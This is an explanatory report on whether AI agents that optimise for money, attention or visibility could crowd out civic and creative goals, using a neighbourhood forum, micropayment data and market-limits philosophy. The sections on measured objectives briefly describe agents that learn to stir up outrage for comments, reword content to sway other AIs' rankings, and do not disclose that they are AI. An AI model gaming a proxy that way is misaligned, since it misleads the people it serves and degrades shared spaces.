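# Can AI agents that optimise for money, attention or visibility displace civic and creative goals?

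## What would it mean for AI agents to displace non-market goals?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as buying, negotiating or posting, with little step-by-step human direction. People and firms have begun to use agents to trade and to compete for attention, and they tend to judge them by results that are easy to count, such as profit, clicks and how often customers pick one offer over another. Economists see large savings in using agents to trade, since much of the cost of any trade is the time people spend finding each other and agreeing terms. Another concern is that agents that are good at earning money and attention will leave less room for things people value for other reasons, such as an honest argument about the school budget or a song that nobody will ever sell.

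A neighbourhood forum is a convenient test case because it already mixes selling with civic talk. Residents of a town might use one to post about road closures and lost cats, argue about the school budget, lend each other ladders and sell old furniture. Some residents and a few shops might then let AI agents post and reply for them. Meta (2026) already offers sellers on Facebook Marketplace AI tools that draft a listing from photographs, suggest a price based on similar items nearby and reply to buyers who ask whether something is still available.

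### Agents and their principals

Definitions of an agent vary by field. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *How to Count AIs* (2026), covers any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a thermostat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It required each of the 30 systems it documented to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level objective (its example is "make money"), act on the world through tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires software to generate its own course of action, which excludes a robot that follows a predefined path. By that standard, a script that reposts the same advert every Monday is not an agent, but software is one if a resident tells it to sell a bicycle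 and it then writes the listing, answers questions, lowers the price and picks a buyer.

The resident with the bicycle is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that people delegate when they lack a skill or when delegation is more efficient. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines the principal by control, as whoever sets the agent's goals and keeps the authority to revoke or override them. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests the AI should weigh although it does not act for them. On the forum, nearly everyone is a third party to any given sale. A stream of misleading or merely tiresome listings makes the forum worse for them, and the seller has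 no particular reason to tell the agent so.

If the forum's owner supplies the agents, a resident may not realise that their agent also works for the owner. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that agents supplied by platform companies are likely to give those companies more control over users' attention and a larger cut of transactions. Neighbours may not even know that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. This also makes it hard to measure agents' effect on a forum, because counting their posts requires identifying them first.

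### Why agents get a measured objective

A measured objective is the quantity a principal or developer uses to score or train an agent, as a stand-in for what people want. Part of the reason for using one is technical, since developers build AI systems to achieve objectives. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares writing a reward for an AI system to writing a contract. Both are incomplete because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses house sales to show how much this incompleteness can vary. A simple score serves a seller fairly well, because the seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. It serves a buyer badly, because the buyer may care about dozens of things at once, such as the commute, the schools and the age of the roof.

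Principals do not have to rely on a score alone, because they can give agents instructions in ordinary language, including about manners. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, and one participant asked for an agent that coworkers would think of as nice and not as a haggler. Still, a score is the easy way for a principal to choose between two agents, or for a developer to train one over many trial runs.

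Capital, meaning money or other assets, is one of the three measured objectives that matter most for the worry about displacement. The bicycle seller's agent pursues capital when the seller judges the agent by the sale price. Hadfield and Koh quote a more ambitious example, an instruction to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

The second objective is attention, which in practice means engagement, or countable reactions such as clicks, comments and viewing time. A café's agent pursues attention if the owner scores it on the number of comments under its posts. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that social media companies can easily measure and optimise such quantities, which leave out the quality of public discourse. If outrage draws comments, a system that learns from comments will learn to produce outrage. This is an argument about incentives,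 not a measured effect, and developers can choose other objectives. Askell and Carlsmith, for instance, want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

The last objective is visibility, which is how likely a person's or firm's content or service is to be shown, ranked or selected. A plumber's agent pursues it by rewording his forum profile until residents' AI assistants name him whenever somebody asks for a plumber, even if no human ever reads the profile. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes this shift in online shopping. Once buyers use AI assistants, a seller gains by writing descriptions that make the assistant more likely to buy, whatever a person would have thought of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that recommender systems and generative models increasingly filter which ideas reach people, and so influence a society's goals. On the forum, if the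 plumber gets the place at the top of the page, the notice about Tuesday's budget meeting appears lower down.

### Non-market goals, paid and unpaid

A non-market goal is something people value and pursue for reasons other than sale or reward. Civic goals concern the shared life and decisions of a community, such as voting with some knowledge of the issues, attending a public meeting or helping a neighbour after a flood. Creative goals concern making something for its own sake, such as a mural, a poem or a garage band's first song. Maintaining shared knowledge, as Wikipedia's volunteers do, is both a civic and a creative goal.

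Displacement would look different for civic and creative goals. Civic goals usually need other people, so even a moderate fall in turnout can do real damage. A town meeting that only three residents attend has failed, however devoted they are. A poet can keep writing alone, so the more likely harm is that poets lose time or readers, or come to write only what sells. Counting participants therefore captures a good deal of what matters about a town meeting, but much less of what matters about poetry.

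People can be paid for work that serves civic or creative goals. Musicians sell tickets, and town clerks draw salaries. Front Porch Forum, a company that runs a moderated online forum for every town in Vermont, is a real counterpart to the forum imagined here. According to *The friendliest social network you've never heard of*, a profile of the company, 12 of its 30 full-time employees spend their days reading every post before publication and rejecting personal attacks, misinformation and spam. Their work serves a civic goal, though fewer people would probably do it without pay. Displacement would occur if the company put money first when the two conflicted. The founder says he would love people's attention for ten minutes a day, whereas a firm that treated attention as its objective would seek more.

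Local forums full of things for sale can also prompt people to take part in civic life. In *Front Porch Forum*, Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024) surveyed the forum's members in February 2023 and asked what they had done in the past year or so because of something they saw on it. Of the 13,473 people who answered, about 6% of the membership, 60.6% had attended a local event or public meeting, 53.2% had discussed local issues with a neighbour, and 51.1% had bought something from a local business. These figures are self-reported, and the respondents were presumably keener than most members. The survey also cannot show how much of this activity would have happened without the forum.

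Nextdoor, a larger neighbourhood network, is a harder case. MediaPost's *Nextdoor Uses Neighbor Recommendations, AI To Promote Local Businesses* (2026) reports that the company uses its members' recommendations, along with AI, to promote local firms. A neighbour who recommends an electrician does a free favour, and somebody else now earns money from it. This may not harm the favour itself, but displacement would begin if the commercial use led neighbours to stop giving recommendations or to give less honest ones.

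### Four claims in one

Displacement occurs when economic optimisation reduces the pursuit or achievement of a non-market goal. The claim that AI agents will cause displacement contains four smaller claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would support it on the forum | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing: agents can price interactions that used to be free | Residents start to charge for things they used to lend or do for nothing | Agents only handle sales that residents made anyway, or arrange free exchanges just as often |
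| Crowding: a price weakens people's other motives | After a trial of paid lending ends, residents lend less than people in towns that never tried it | Free lending returns to its old level, or never fell |
| Neglect: agents neglect or damage what their objective leaves out | Given the same goods to sell, agents write less accurate posts when their score depends on sales | Accuracy holds steady or improves as sales rise |
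| Spread: competition multiplies such agents until other goals lose resources | As agents multiply, moderators' time, volunteers or readers of civic posts become scarcer | Agents stay few, or income from selling pays for more moderation |

The case for pricing starts from transaction costs, the effort of finding a partner, agreeing terms and seeing a deal through. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut these costs enough that people will attempt things they would not have bothered with before. People rarely charge $2 to lend a ladder, partly because agreeing on the price would take longer and feel more awkward than the $2 is worth. Two agents could agree on it in seconds, but they could arrange a free loan just as quickly. The agents in Anthropic's trial struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one of them also offered its principal's colleague a free day with the principal's dog.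 The colleague's agent accepted, and the day went ahead. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that arrangements can become easier to make without being priced.

Suppose residents begin to charge for ladders. Whether that matters depends on motivation crowding (or "crowding"), the weakening of a person's non-financial reasons for doing something when money is attached to it. The test in the table is based on what happens after the charges end, because people will borrow fewer ladders while a fee makes them more expensive, even if their neighbours are as generous as before. If lending stays low after the fee ends, something other than the price has changed.

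An agent can neglect a non-market goal even when nobody charges for anything. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, imagine agents assessing whether a city should clear a green space to build a charging station. An agent optimised for short-term economic gain would probably favour the station's revenue, while one that prioritised human welfare might weigh sustainability and long-term benefits to people. This thought experiment illustrates the claim but does not test it. Neglect is also different from damage. A café's agent neglects the budget meeting if it never mentions it, but so does any tool built for another purpose. The agent damages the meeting if it stirs up a quarrel to collect comments, or if its posts push the meeting notice down the page.

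How often the notice gets pushed down depends on how many agents there are and how hard they compete. If one shop's agent posts every hour, its rivals have reason to do the same, and all of them may end up with fewer readers than when each posted once a week. Shahidi and colleagues point out more generally that using agents can make sense for each person and firm and still leave everyone worse off. A theoretical model by the economists Ely and Szentes, summarised by Hadfield and Koh, has a far more drastic outcome. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly tell well-functioning machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart perfectly, so a forum whose moderators read every post has at least some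 protection against a similar outcome.

The most aggressive agents may also gain no competitive advantage. In Anthropic's trial, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price once the analysis accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with coworkers, so the results could differ in a market of strangers and corporations.

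AI agents could displace civic and creative goals in two ways. Pricing and crowding together change people's motives. With neglect and spread, people's motives stay the same, but the agents use up the space, time or trust that civic and creative work needs. A finding that prices do not make people less generous would rule out the first way but not the second.

### Why a growing market share is not enough

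Suppose a residents' forum gets 100 posts a week, of which 60 are civic and 40 are offers for sale. If AI agents then add 300 more offers, the civic share drops from 60% to 15%, even though residents still write 60 civic posts a week. Something similar happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) classed 62.8% of posts there as token transactions, but conversation kept growing, mostly among agents other than those posting the transactions.

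The unchanged 60 posts do not settle the question either, because residents may no longer find them among the offers. A survey by Stroud and colleagues gives some reason for concern. After adjusting for other differences, they found that members of the busiest forums rated Front Porch Forum at 3.55 out of 5 on a set of civic qualities, against 3.84 in the quietest. Their comparison did not isolate sale posts, and busy towns may differ from quiet ones in ways the survey missed. It would be better to count how many people came to the budget meeting, how many could say what was in the budget and how many lent a ladder, rather than just posts.

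If those numbers fall, agents may not be the cause, since interest in the school budget drops every year after the vote. A forum company could learn more by admitting agents in some towns several months before others and comparing how the numbers change in each group. It would also have to look beyond its own site, because residents who tire of the listings may move the budget argument to a private group chat. That would reduce civic posts on the forum without necessarily harming the town, though newcomers might be left out because nobody invited them to the chat.

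## Can AI agents put a price on every interaction?

Charging a neighbour $2 to borrow a ladder is rarely worth the transaction costs, such as agreeing the price, collecting the money and perhaps settling a dispute over damage. By handling these tasks, AI agents could make charging more common even if people remained just as generous.

Shahidi and colleagues start from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. Much of that cost is human labour, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Agents could do all of this very cheaply.

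### Finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing the deal

Agents most obviously reduce the work of finding someone to trade with. A person looking for a plumber reads a few reviews and rings two or three numbers, while an agent can read every review and ask for dozens of quotes at once. The internet mostly failed to push sellers of the same thing towards one price, despite many economists' expectations, partly because sellers found ways to make their offers hard to compare. Shahidi and colleagues think shopping by agents may run into the same tactics.

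AI agents make bargaining cheaper because they need only computing power. People settle early because they are busy or bored, but an agent could haggle over 2 cents, or start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. It may have to hide how much its customer would pay, though, because a seller who knows this can charge more.

Agents could also improve ways of allocating things without prices. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, people on one side apply to their first choices. Those on the other side provisionally keep the applicant they like best and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This repeats until the applications stop. Few markets use it, probably because ranking many options is hard work. An agent could produce the ranking from a written description of what its principal likes, and a forum could then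 match borrowers with ladders without charging anyone.

Enforcement is harder. According to Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026*, a US seller who takes cards through the payment company Stripe pays $15 whenever a customer disputes a payment. That equals the takings from 1,500 one-cent sales. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says it is not settled who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing, or how to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. For sums this small, the buyer's realistic remedy is to avoid that seller in future. This works only if the buyer's agent can recognise the seller, but a seller can easily use software to set up a new identity.

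### How cheap agents could create new charges

When asking takes no effort, people make too many requests. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where customised cover letters that are easy to produce have brought many firms several times more applicants than in earlier years and made it harder to choose among them. A letter that took an evening to write also used to show that the applicant cared about the job. On the forum, a ladder's owner might get 50 polite requests from agents and have no way to tell which neighbour has a blocked gutter.

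Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging people to act, for instance with a fee for each post. Websites that have never charged per request may also start to charge agents for the extra traffic, as some already charge AI crawlers. In that case, a forum would charge because free posting had become unworkable, and the fee would apply to a notice about a budget meeting as well as to a bicycle advert. The forum could instead require people to log in or to prove that each account belongs to a different human. One existing system does this by scanning the iris, which is a lot to require of someone who only wants to post a notice about a lost cat.

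### What it costs to collect one cent

Even if two agents agree on a price, the fee for processing a small payment can exceed the payment itself. Kriss and Aebischer's *Stripe Fees* gives Stripe's standard US charge for an online card payment as 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a one-cent sale, Stripe rounds the fee to 30 cents, so the seller loses 29 cents. The fee exceeds the price on any sale below about 31 cents. It falls to a tenth of the price at about $4.23, the solution to 0.30 + 0.029p = 0.10p, where p is the price in dollars.

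A micropayment is a payment so small, often a cent or less, that ordinary card fees would exceed it. Engineers wanted the web to support such payments from early on. According to Visa, in 1997 they reserved a status code, 402 or "Payment Required", for a time when paying for a page would be as routine as loading it. Card fees ruled out such small payments, and the web came to rely on advertising. Much of what people now read for free is therefore already part of a market, because advertisers fund it, and a charge of one cent per article might replace an advert rather than put a price on something given freely.

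The newer systems mostly use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The most widely used system for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and named after the old status code. Suppose a resident's agent is planning a street party and needs a detailed weather forecast that costs one cent. The resident has already put a few dollars of stablecoin in the agent's digital wallet.

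1. The agent asks the weather service's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price and how to pay.
3. The agent checks the price against its budget, signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, meaning an intermediary that handles the payment, verifies the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator pays the network's fee.
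5. The server sends the forecast.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts total network fees at about $355,583 for 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is a quarter of the price of the forecast, and sellers can ignore it only while facilitators are willing to cover it. Stripe charged 1.5% for its own stablecoin payments at launch, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stripe Charges 1.5% for Stablecoin Transfers That Cost $0.0002 On-Chain* (2025).

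| Way of paying | Charge | On a one-cent forecast | On a $2 ladder loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card through Stripe | 2.9% plus 30 cents | 30 cents | 36 cents |
| Stablecoin through Stripe | 1.5% | 0.015 cents, before rounding | 3 cents |
| x402 on the Base blockchain | About 0.26 cents, which the facilitator pays | 0.26 cents | 0.26 cents |

In June 2026 the card company Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service that lets agents pay each other as little as a fraction of a cent. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard built its agent tool on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. Whether a one-cent sale makes sense on Mastercard's network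 will depend on the fees Mastercard charges sellers.

### What agents have actually bought

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The cumulative number of payments rose from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. Developers gave agents budgets for computing power, live web data and tools that check code, few of which people used to provide to each other as favours.

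The count also includes many payments that weren't purchases. Ling and colleagues traced the 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and found that 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, nearly all in November 2025. Another 64% of payments passed between linked wallets, which could be fakery or a company's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% went to wallets with no detected link to the payer.

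Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount shown to have reached services in x402's main catalogue, and the upper one is everything they could not prove to be fictitious. The range is wide because a blockchain does not record who controls a wallet. The catalogue also suggests there was little to buy. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to just 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

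Even a real purchase may not involve an AI agent, because a simple script can follow the same five steps. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, tried to distinguish agents from scripts. Hodge counted $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like it came from agents. Hodge assumed that an agent's payments vary in size, so his test would miss an agent that buys the same forecast at the same price every morning.

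Much of the early rush was speculation. Hodge found that trade in late 2025 consisted largely of people acquiring new tokens, many probably "meme" tokens with no use beyond betting on their price. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value of x402 payments then fell about 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that payments above $1, rather than tiny ones, made up roughly 95% of the value by early 2026.

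Agents that shop for consumers are a separate business and have had a mixed start. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* found that few US consumers used Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, and that use stayed flat until OpenAI dropped it. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that such agents had brought the industry to "a bit of a turning point". He has a commercial interest in that claim, but low use of one checkout feature is also weak evidence about whether people will use agents that can shop anywhere.

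Forecasts are much larger than anything measured so far. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce worldwide by 2030, according to *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026). That estimate mostly concerns things that already have a price, such as flights. *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (PYMNTS, 2026) says a move from monthly subscriptions to charges of a few cents per use is under way, but this too mostly concerns things people already pay for. Both changes could happen in full without people starting to charge for favours such as lending a neighbour a ladder.

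### Deciding whether something is worth a cent

In the 1990s the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that better payment technology would not solve one problem with micropayments, which is that buyers still have to decide whether each thing is worth its price. He called this effort a mental transaction cost. For somebody who values their time at $20 an hour, 1.8 seconds is worth a cent. Hardly anyone can judge an article from its headline that fast, so the time spent deciding whether to buy a one-cent article is worth more than the article's price.

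An agent can replace hundreds of these decisions with one. A reader might allow it $5 a month and describe what they like to read, and the agent could buy 500 articles at a cent each without asking again. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment by three of them that gives some reason to think this could work. People who do small paid tasks online described in writing which ones they prefer. One of them, for example, liked puzzles and refused anything that involved recording audio. An AI model that used such descriptions ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller set for themselves. Paid tasks are a favourable case, though, because pay and length are easier to describe in advance than what makes an essay worth reading.

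Better models will misread instructions less often, but Shahidi and colleagues expect that people may still struggle to say what they want. People also have to trust the agent with their money. CryptoSlate notes that many wallets still ask a person to approve payments, and that the approval can cost more than the payment. A spending cap is the obvious compromise, and EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business now offers limits on budget and time. A cap limits the damage from bad purchases, but the reader still has to check occasionally whether the 500 articles were any good. Agents therefore reduce Szabo's cost a great deal for routine purchases but much less for matters of taste.

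### What stays out of reach

An agent can buy only what somebody can describe and check. A family could pay a neighbour to visit an elderly parent for half an hour three times a week, and the neighbour's phone could confirm the visits. But a contract probably couldn't cover whether the neighbour listened. Agents can still put a price on the visits, but any listening remains a gift.

Other things no longer serve their purpose when people know they were bought. If an electrician pays for a recommendation, neighbours who know about the payment learn nothing from it about his wiring. A bought apology has the same flaw. This is a practical limit on what money can buy, separate from any moral objection to the sale. But an electrician who can hide the payment still gains from it, which harms everyone who relies on honest recommendations.

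Societies forbid some trades, known as blocked exchanges, because they think certain things should not be for sale. US federal law, for example, bans buying votes in federal elections and selling kidneys for transplant. The secret ballot helps enforce the ban on buying votes because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. Agents may make such bans harder to enforce. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger most financial checks, and that most agents' owners have not registered them publicly. A market can also form around something the law keeps free. A council may admit everyone to a hearing at no charge, but an agent could still hire somebody to stand in the queue.

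Taken literally, "every interaction" is an exaggeration. Agents could plausibly price almost any request that one piece of software makes to another, down to about a cent, because software can describe, deliver and check what it sells. Between people, they can price only the parts that somebody can specify and may legally sell. The ladder loan meets both conditions, and collecting a $2 payment would cost very little. Once an agent handles the rest, the loan stays free mainly because the owner wants to lend the ladder, so much depends on how an offer of money affects that wish.

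## Does paying for something damage its other value?

Someone who usually lends out their ladder for free might gladly accept an offer of $2, or might feel slightly insulted by it. Philosophers have asked whether such a payment makes the loan worse, regardless of how the owner feels. Economists have mostly tested the narrower question of whether offers of money make people less willing to act for free. The two questions can have different answers, since a payment might make a favour worse without changing how many favours people do.

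### Friends, kidneys and wedding toasts

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) points out that money cannot buy friendship or a sincere apology, but that a bought kidney works as well as a donated one. Anyone who objects to selling kidneys therefore needs a different reason.

Sandel (1998) gives two such reasons in his lectures *What Money Can't Buy*. The fairness objection, which he then called the argument from coercion, is about consent. The usual defence of a sale, that both sides agreed to it, works only if both could reasonably have refused. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family could not. The objection is to poverty as much as to markets, and it would not apply in a society where nobody was desperate.

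The corruption objection would apply even in that society. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some goods depend on particular attitudes, as friendship depends on sympathy and generosity.
2. To buy or sell a good is to treat it as something to use or profit from.
3. For some goods that is the wrong attitude, and it can drive out the right one.
4. Selling those goods therefore damages them, even if buyer and seller are equally rich and both are happy with the deal.

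In an essay for Boston Review, Sandel applies this to wedding toasts. One website sold best man's speeches for $149. Such a speech might move the groom to tears, but most grooms would think less of it if they learned it was bought. Sandel concludes that a bought toast succeeds partly by deceiving people, and that buying it reduces its value without destroying it.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, as Sandel admits. Defending it means showing which attitude is right for each good. If the answer depends on current custom, the objection no longer holds once custom changes. If it depends on the good having a fixed natural purpose, critics will ask how anyone knows what that purpose is. Sandel suggests comparing disputed cases with clearer ones and revising the judgment on either when they conflict.

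Sandel's discussion of votes illustrates his method. Nobody defends selling a vote for $500, yet a politician may openly promise voters a $500 tax cut. Sandel considers several possible differences, such as the secrecy of bribes and the unreliability of campaign promises, and finds none of them convincing. He concludes that the ban on selling votes makes sense only if a vote is a judgement about the common good, and not just a way for voters to register what they want. This is a little hasty, because a tax cut also reaches people who voted against it and so leaves each voter free to vote either way, while a bribe is payment for voting a certain way.

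Sandel does not think every objectionable sale should be illegal. A ban has drawbacks of its own, and there may be better ways to discourage a practice.

### Keeping money in its place

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer objects more to the influence money has outside the market than to the sale itself. He argues that each kind of good has a meaning shared by the people who use it, which implies how it should be distributed. Public office should go to qualified people, for example, and love to whomever the lover chooses. Success in one sphere should not bring success in another. A café owner who sells a lot of coffee may fairly buy a bigger house, but not a judge's decision or extra votes on the school budget.

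A society keeps money out of other spheres of life by blocking certain exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of Walzer's chapter on money, lists what these blocks cover: human beings, political influence, criminal justice, basic freedoms such as speech and worship, rights to marry and have children, and exemptions from military service and jury duty. Money still has influence in some of these areas. A rich person cannot buy a verdict but can buy a better lawyer, and a firm that cannot buy votes can pay to have its message seen more often.

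Selling visibility is especially likely to damage its other value. Sandel describes how large bookshops began charging publishers tens of thousands of dollars for space in window displays that customers were used to seeing as the staff's own choice. A forum could sell its top slot to the café's agent in the same way. No law forbids this, and many newspapers have paid for civic reporting by selling advertising space.

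Because Walzer relies on shared meanings, he faces an objection similar to the one Sandel faces. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects social meanings and relies too heavily on whether a good can be exchanged for money. Waldron wants people to question what goods mean to them, since a shared meaning can be mistaken.

In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a commitment to freedom itself justifies tighter limits on markets. Her argument does not require everyone to agree on what goods mean. People value things in different ways, such as using a ladder, respecting a colleague or loving a child. Some of these ways need a social practice to support them. For example, nobody can give a gift where everyone treats it as a down payment. If a market takes over such a good, people may lose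 the chance to value it in any other way. A society that wants its members to be free to value things in many ways may therefore have to keep some goods off the market.

The Pomona College course handout *Anderson’s criticism of markets* lists five norms that Anderson thinks suit market goods. Buyers and sellers can be strangers, each looks after their own interests, and the buyer can exclude others from the benefits. The seller responds to what the buyer wants without asking why. A dissatisfied buyer leaves ("exit") instead of arguing for a change ("voice"). All five suit the sale of a second-hand bicycle, but a budget meeting needs nearly the opposite. Residents who disagree have to stay and argue, and it matters whether someone wants a new school roof because the old one leaks or because a relative would get the work.

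Class notes from Pomona College raise two good objections. Whether a market spoils people's attitudes is an empirical question, and even if it does, restricting the market may make some people freer and others less free. The writer also admits that he would rather watch people in a clean private shopping mall than in a dirty, dangerous public park.

### Satz's four tests

The philosopher Debra Satz agrees that markets shape people but doubts that corruption is the main problem. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, she points out that people can think of food as a basic human need and still sell spaghetti, and that a paid carer can love the children she looks after. She adds that paying someone to write a toast may be tasteless, but a liberal society gives people the right to be crude.

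In *Why Some Things Should Not Be For Sale*, Satz (2010) instead asks whether people can deal with each other as equals before, during and after a sale. She proposes four tests for a "noxious" market, one that a society may need to restrict or ban. Two concern the people who enter the market and two its results. A market that does very badly on even one test can be noxious.

| Test | What makes a market noxious | How it might arise on a forum with agents |
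|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | People lack important information, or depend on others to deal for them | An agent sells a resident's browsing history, and the resident has no idea |
| Vulnerability | One side is desperate, or has far greater need than the other | An agent triples a plumber's price because it can tell that the customer's kitchen is flooding |
| Extreme harm to individuals | The market leaves someone destitute or without a say in their own life | An agent borrows heavily in the name of a resident on a low income |
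| Extreme harm to society | The market undermines people's equal standing, especially as citizens | The highest bidders get the speaking slots at the budget meeting |

A $2 ladder loan passes all four tests, so Satz's theory gives no reason to forbid it. The weak-agency test is still relevant to AI agents, because she explicitly includes markets in which people rely on someone else to transact for them. Her main example is parents who put their children to work. An adult with an AI agent is in a much better position than a child, because the adult can instruct the agent and switch it off, but these controls help less if the adult never learns what the agent agreed to.

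The tests also explain some reactions that are hard to explain on Sandel's view. Satz cites a chain of kidney transplants linking 60 people, in which donors gave kidneys to strangers so that their own relatives could receive one. People who oppose kidney sales tend to accept such chains, although both are a kind of trade. She thinks this is because nobody could buy a place in the chain, so the rich had no advantage over the poor.

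### The case for letting people charge

In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. People may lend a ladder, for example, so they may also charge for lending it. Selling a child is wrong on this view because it is also wrong to give a child away like a possession. Brennan has even defended selling votes, provided the seller votes in a way that would be acceptable without payment.

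Brennan and Jaworski call many arguments against markets "semiotic" objections, complaints that a sale expresses the wrong attitude. An article on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians interprets Sandel, Anderson and Walzer as making such objections. Brennan and Jaworski reply that what money expresses is a matter of convention. Giving cash at a wedding is polite in some countries and rather crude in others. They argue that if a convention about money stops people from making a trade that would save lives or make them better off, people have good reason to change it.

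This is persuasive about toasts and presents, but less so about practices that depend on many people taking part. One owner who charges $2 to lend a ladder wrongs nobody, but if charging becomes normal, a newcomer may feel unable to ask for a free loan. Brennan and Jaworski can reply that this effect needs evidence, and that a well-designed market might avoid it.

A more radical view is that nearly everything people do for each other is already an exchange. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) summarises the economist Steven Cheung's position that markets and customs lie on a single scale. When a child smiles and gets a sweet, Cheung sees a transaction in which the child pays in social currency. In his account, people use explicit prices when contracts are easy to make and rely on courtesy when contracts are hard to make. Since agents make contracting much easier, his theory would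 predict that they replace some courtesies with explicit prices, and it gives no particular reason to regret this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes market exchange, which people enter out of self-interest, from gifts exchanged to build a relationship. A neighbour who borrows something for free has a reason to say yes when the owner needs help moving a sofa, while one who pays $2 owes nothing afterwards. Neighbours do keep a rough count of favours, so courtesy is partly like a price. But if it were only a price in another form, replacing it with money and then taking the money away should leave people roughly where they started.

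### Fines at the day-care centre

An experiment in Haifa, Israel, came close to testing this. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres that closed at 4 p.m. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled the fine twelve weeks later without explanation. The figures below are averages of the counts for each centre.

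| Period | Late pickups a week, six centres with the fine | Late pickups a week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents were late twice as often under the fine, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The fine being too small to deter parents would not explain the increase, because even a small cost should not make lateness more attractive. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, finds it plausible that parents had felt a duty not to take advantage of the teachers, and came to see lateness as something they could buy.

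Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no change in anyone's morals. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late. They might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child, then learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They would still have known this after the fine ended. The researchers say they cannot rule out either explanation with their data. They also followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, so the experiment cannot show whether the parents eventually returned to their old habits.

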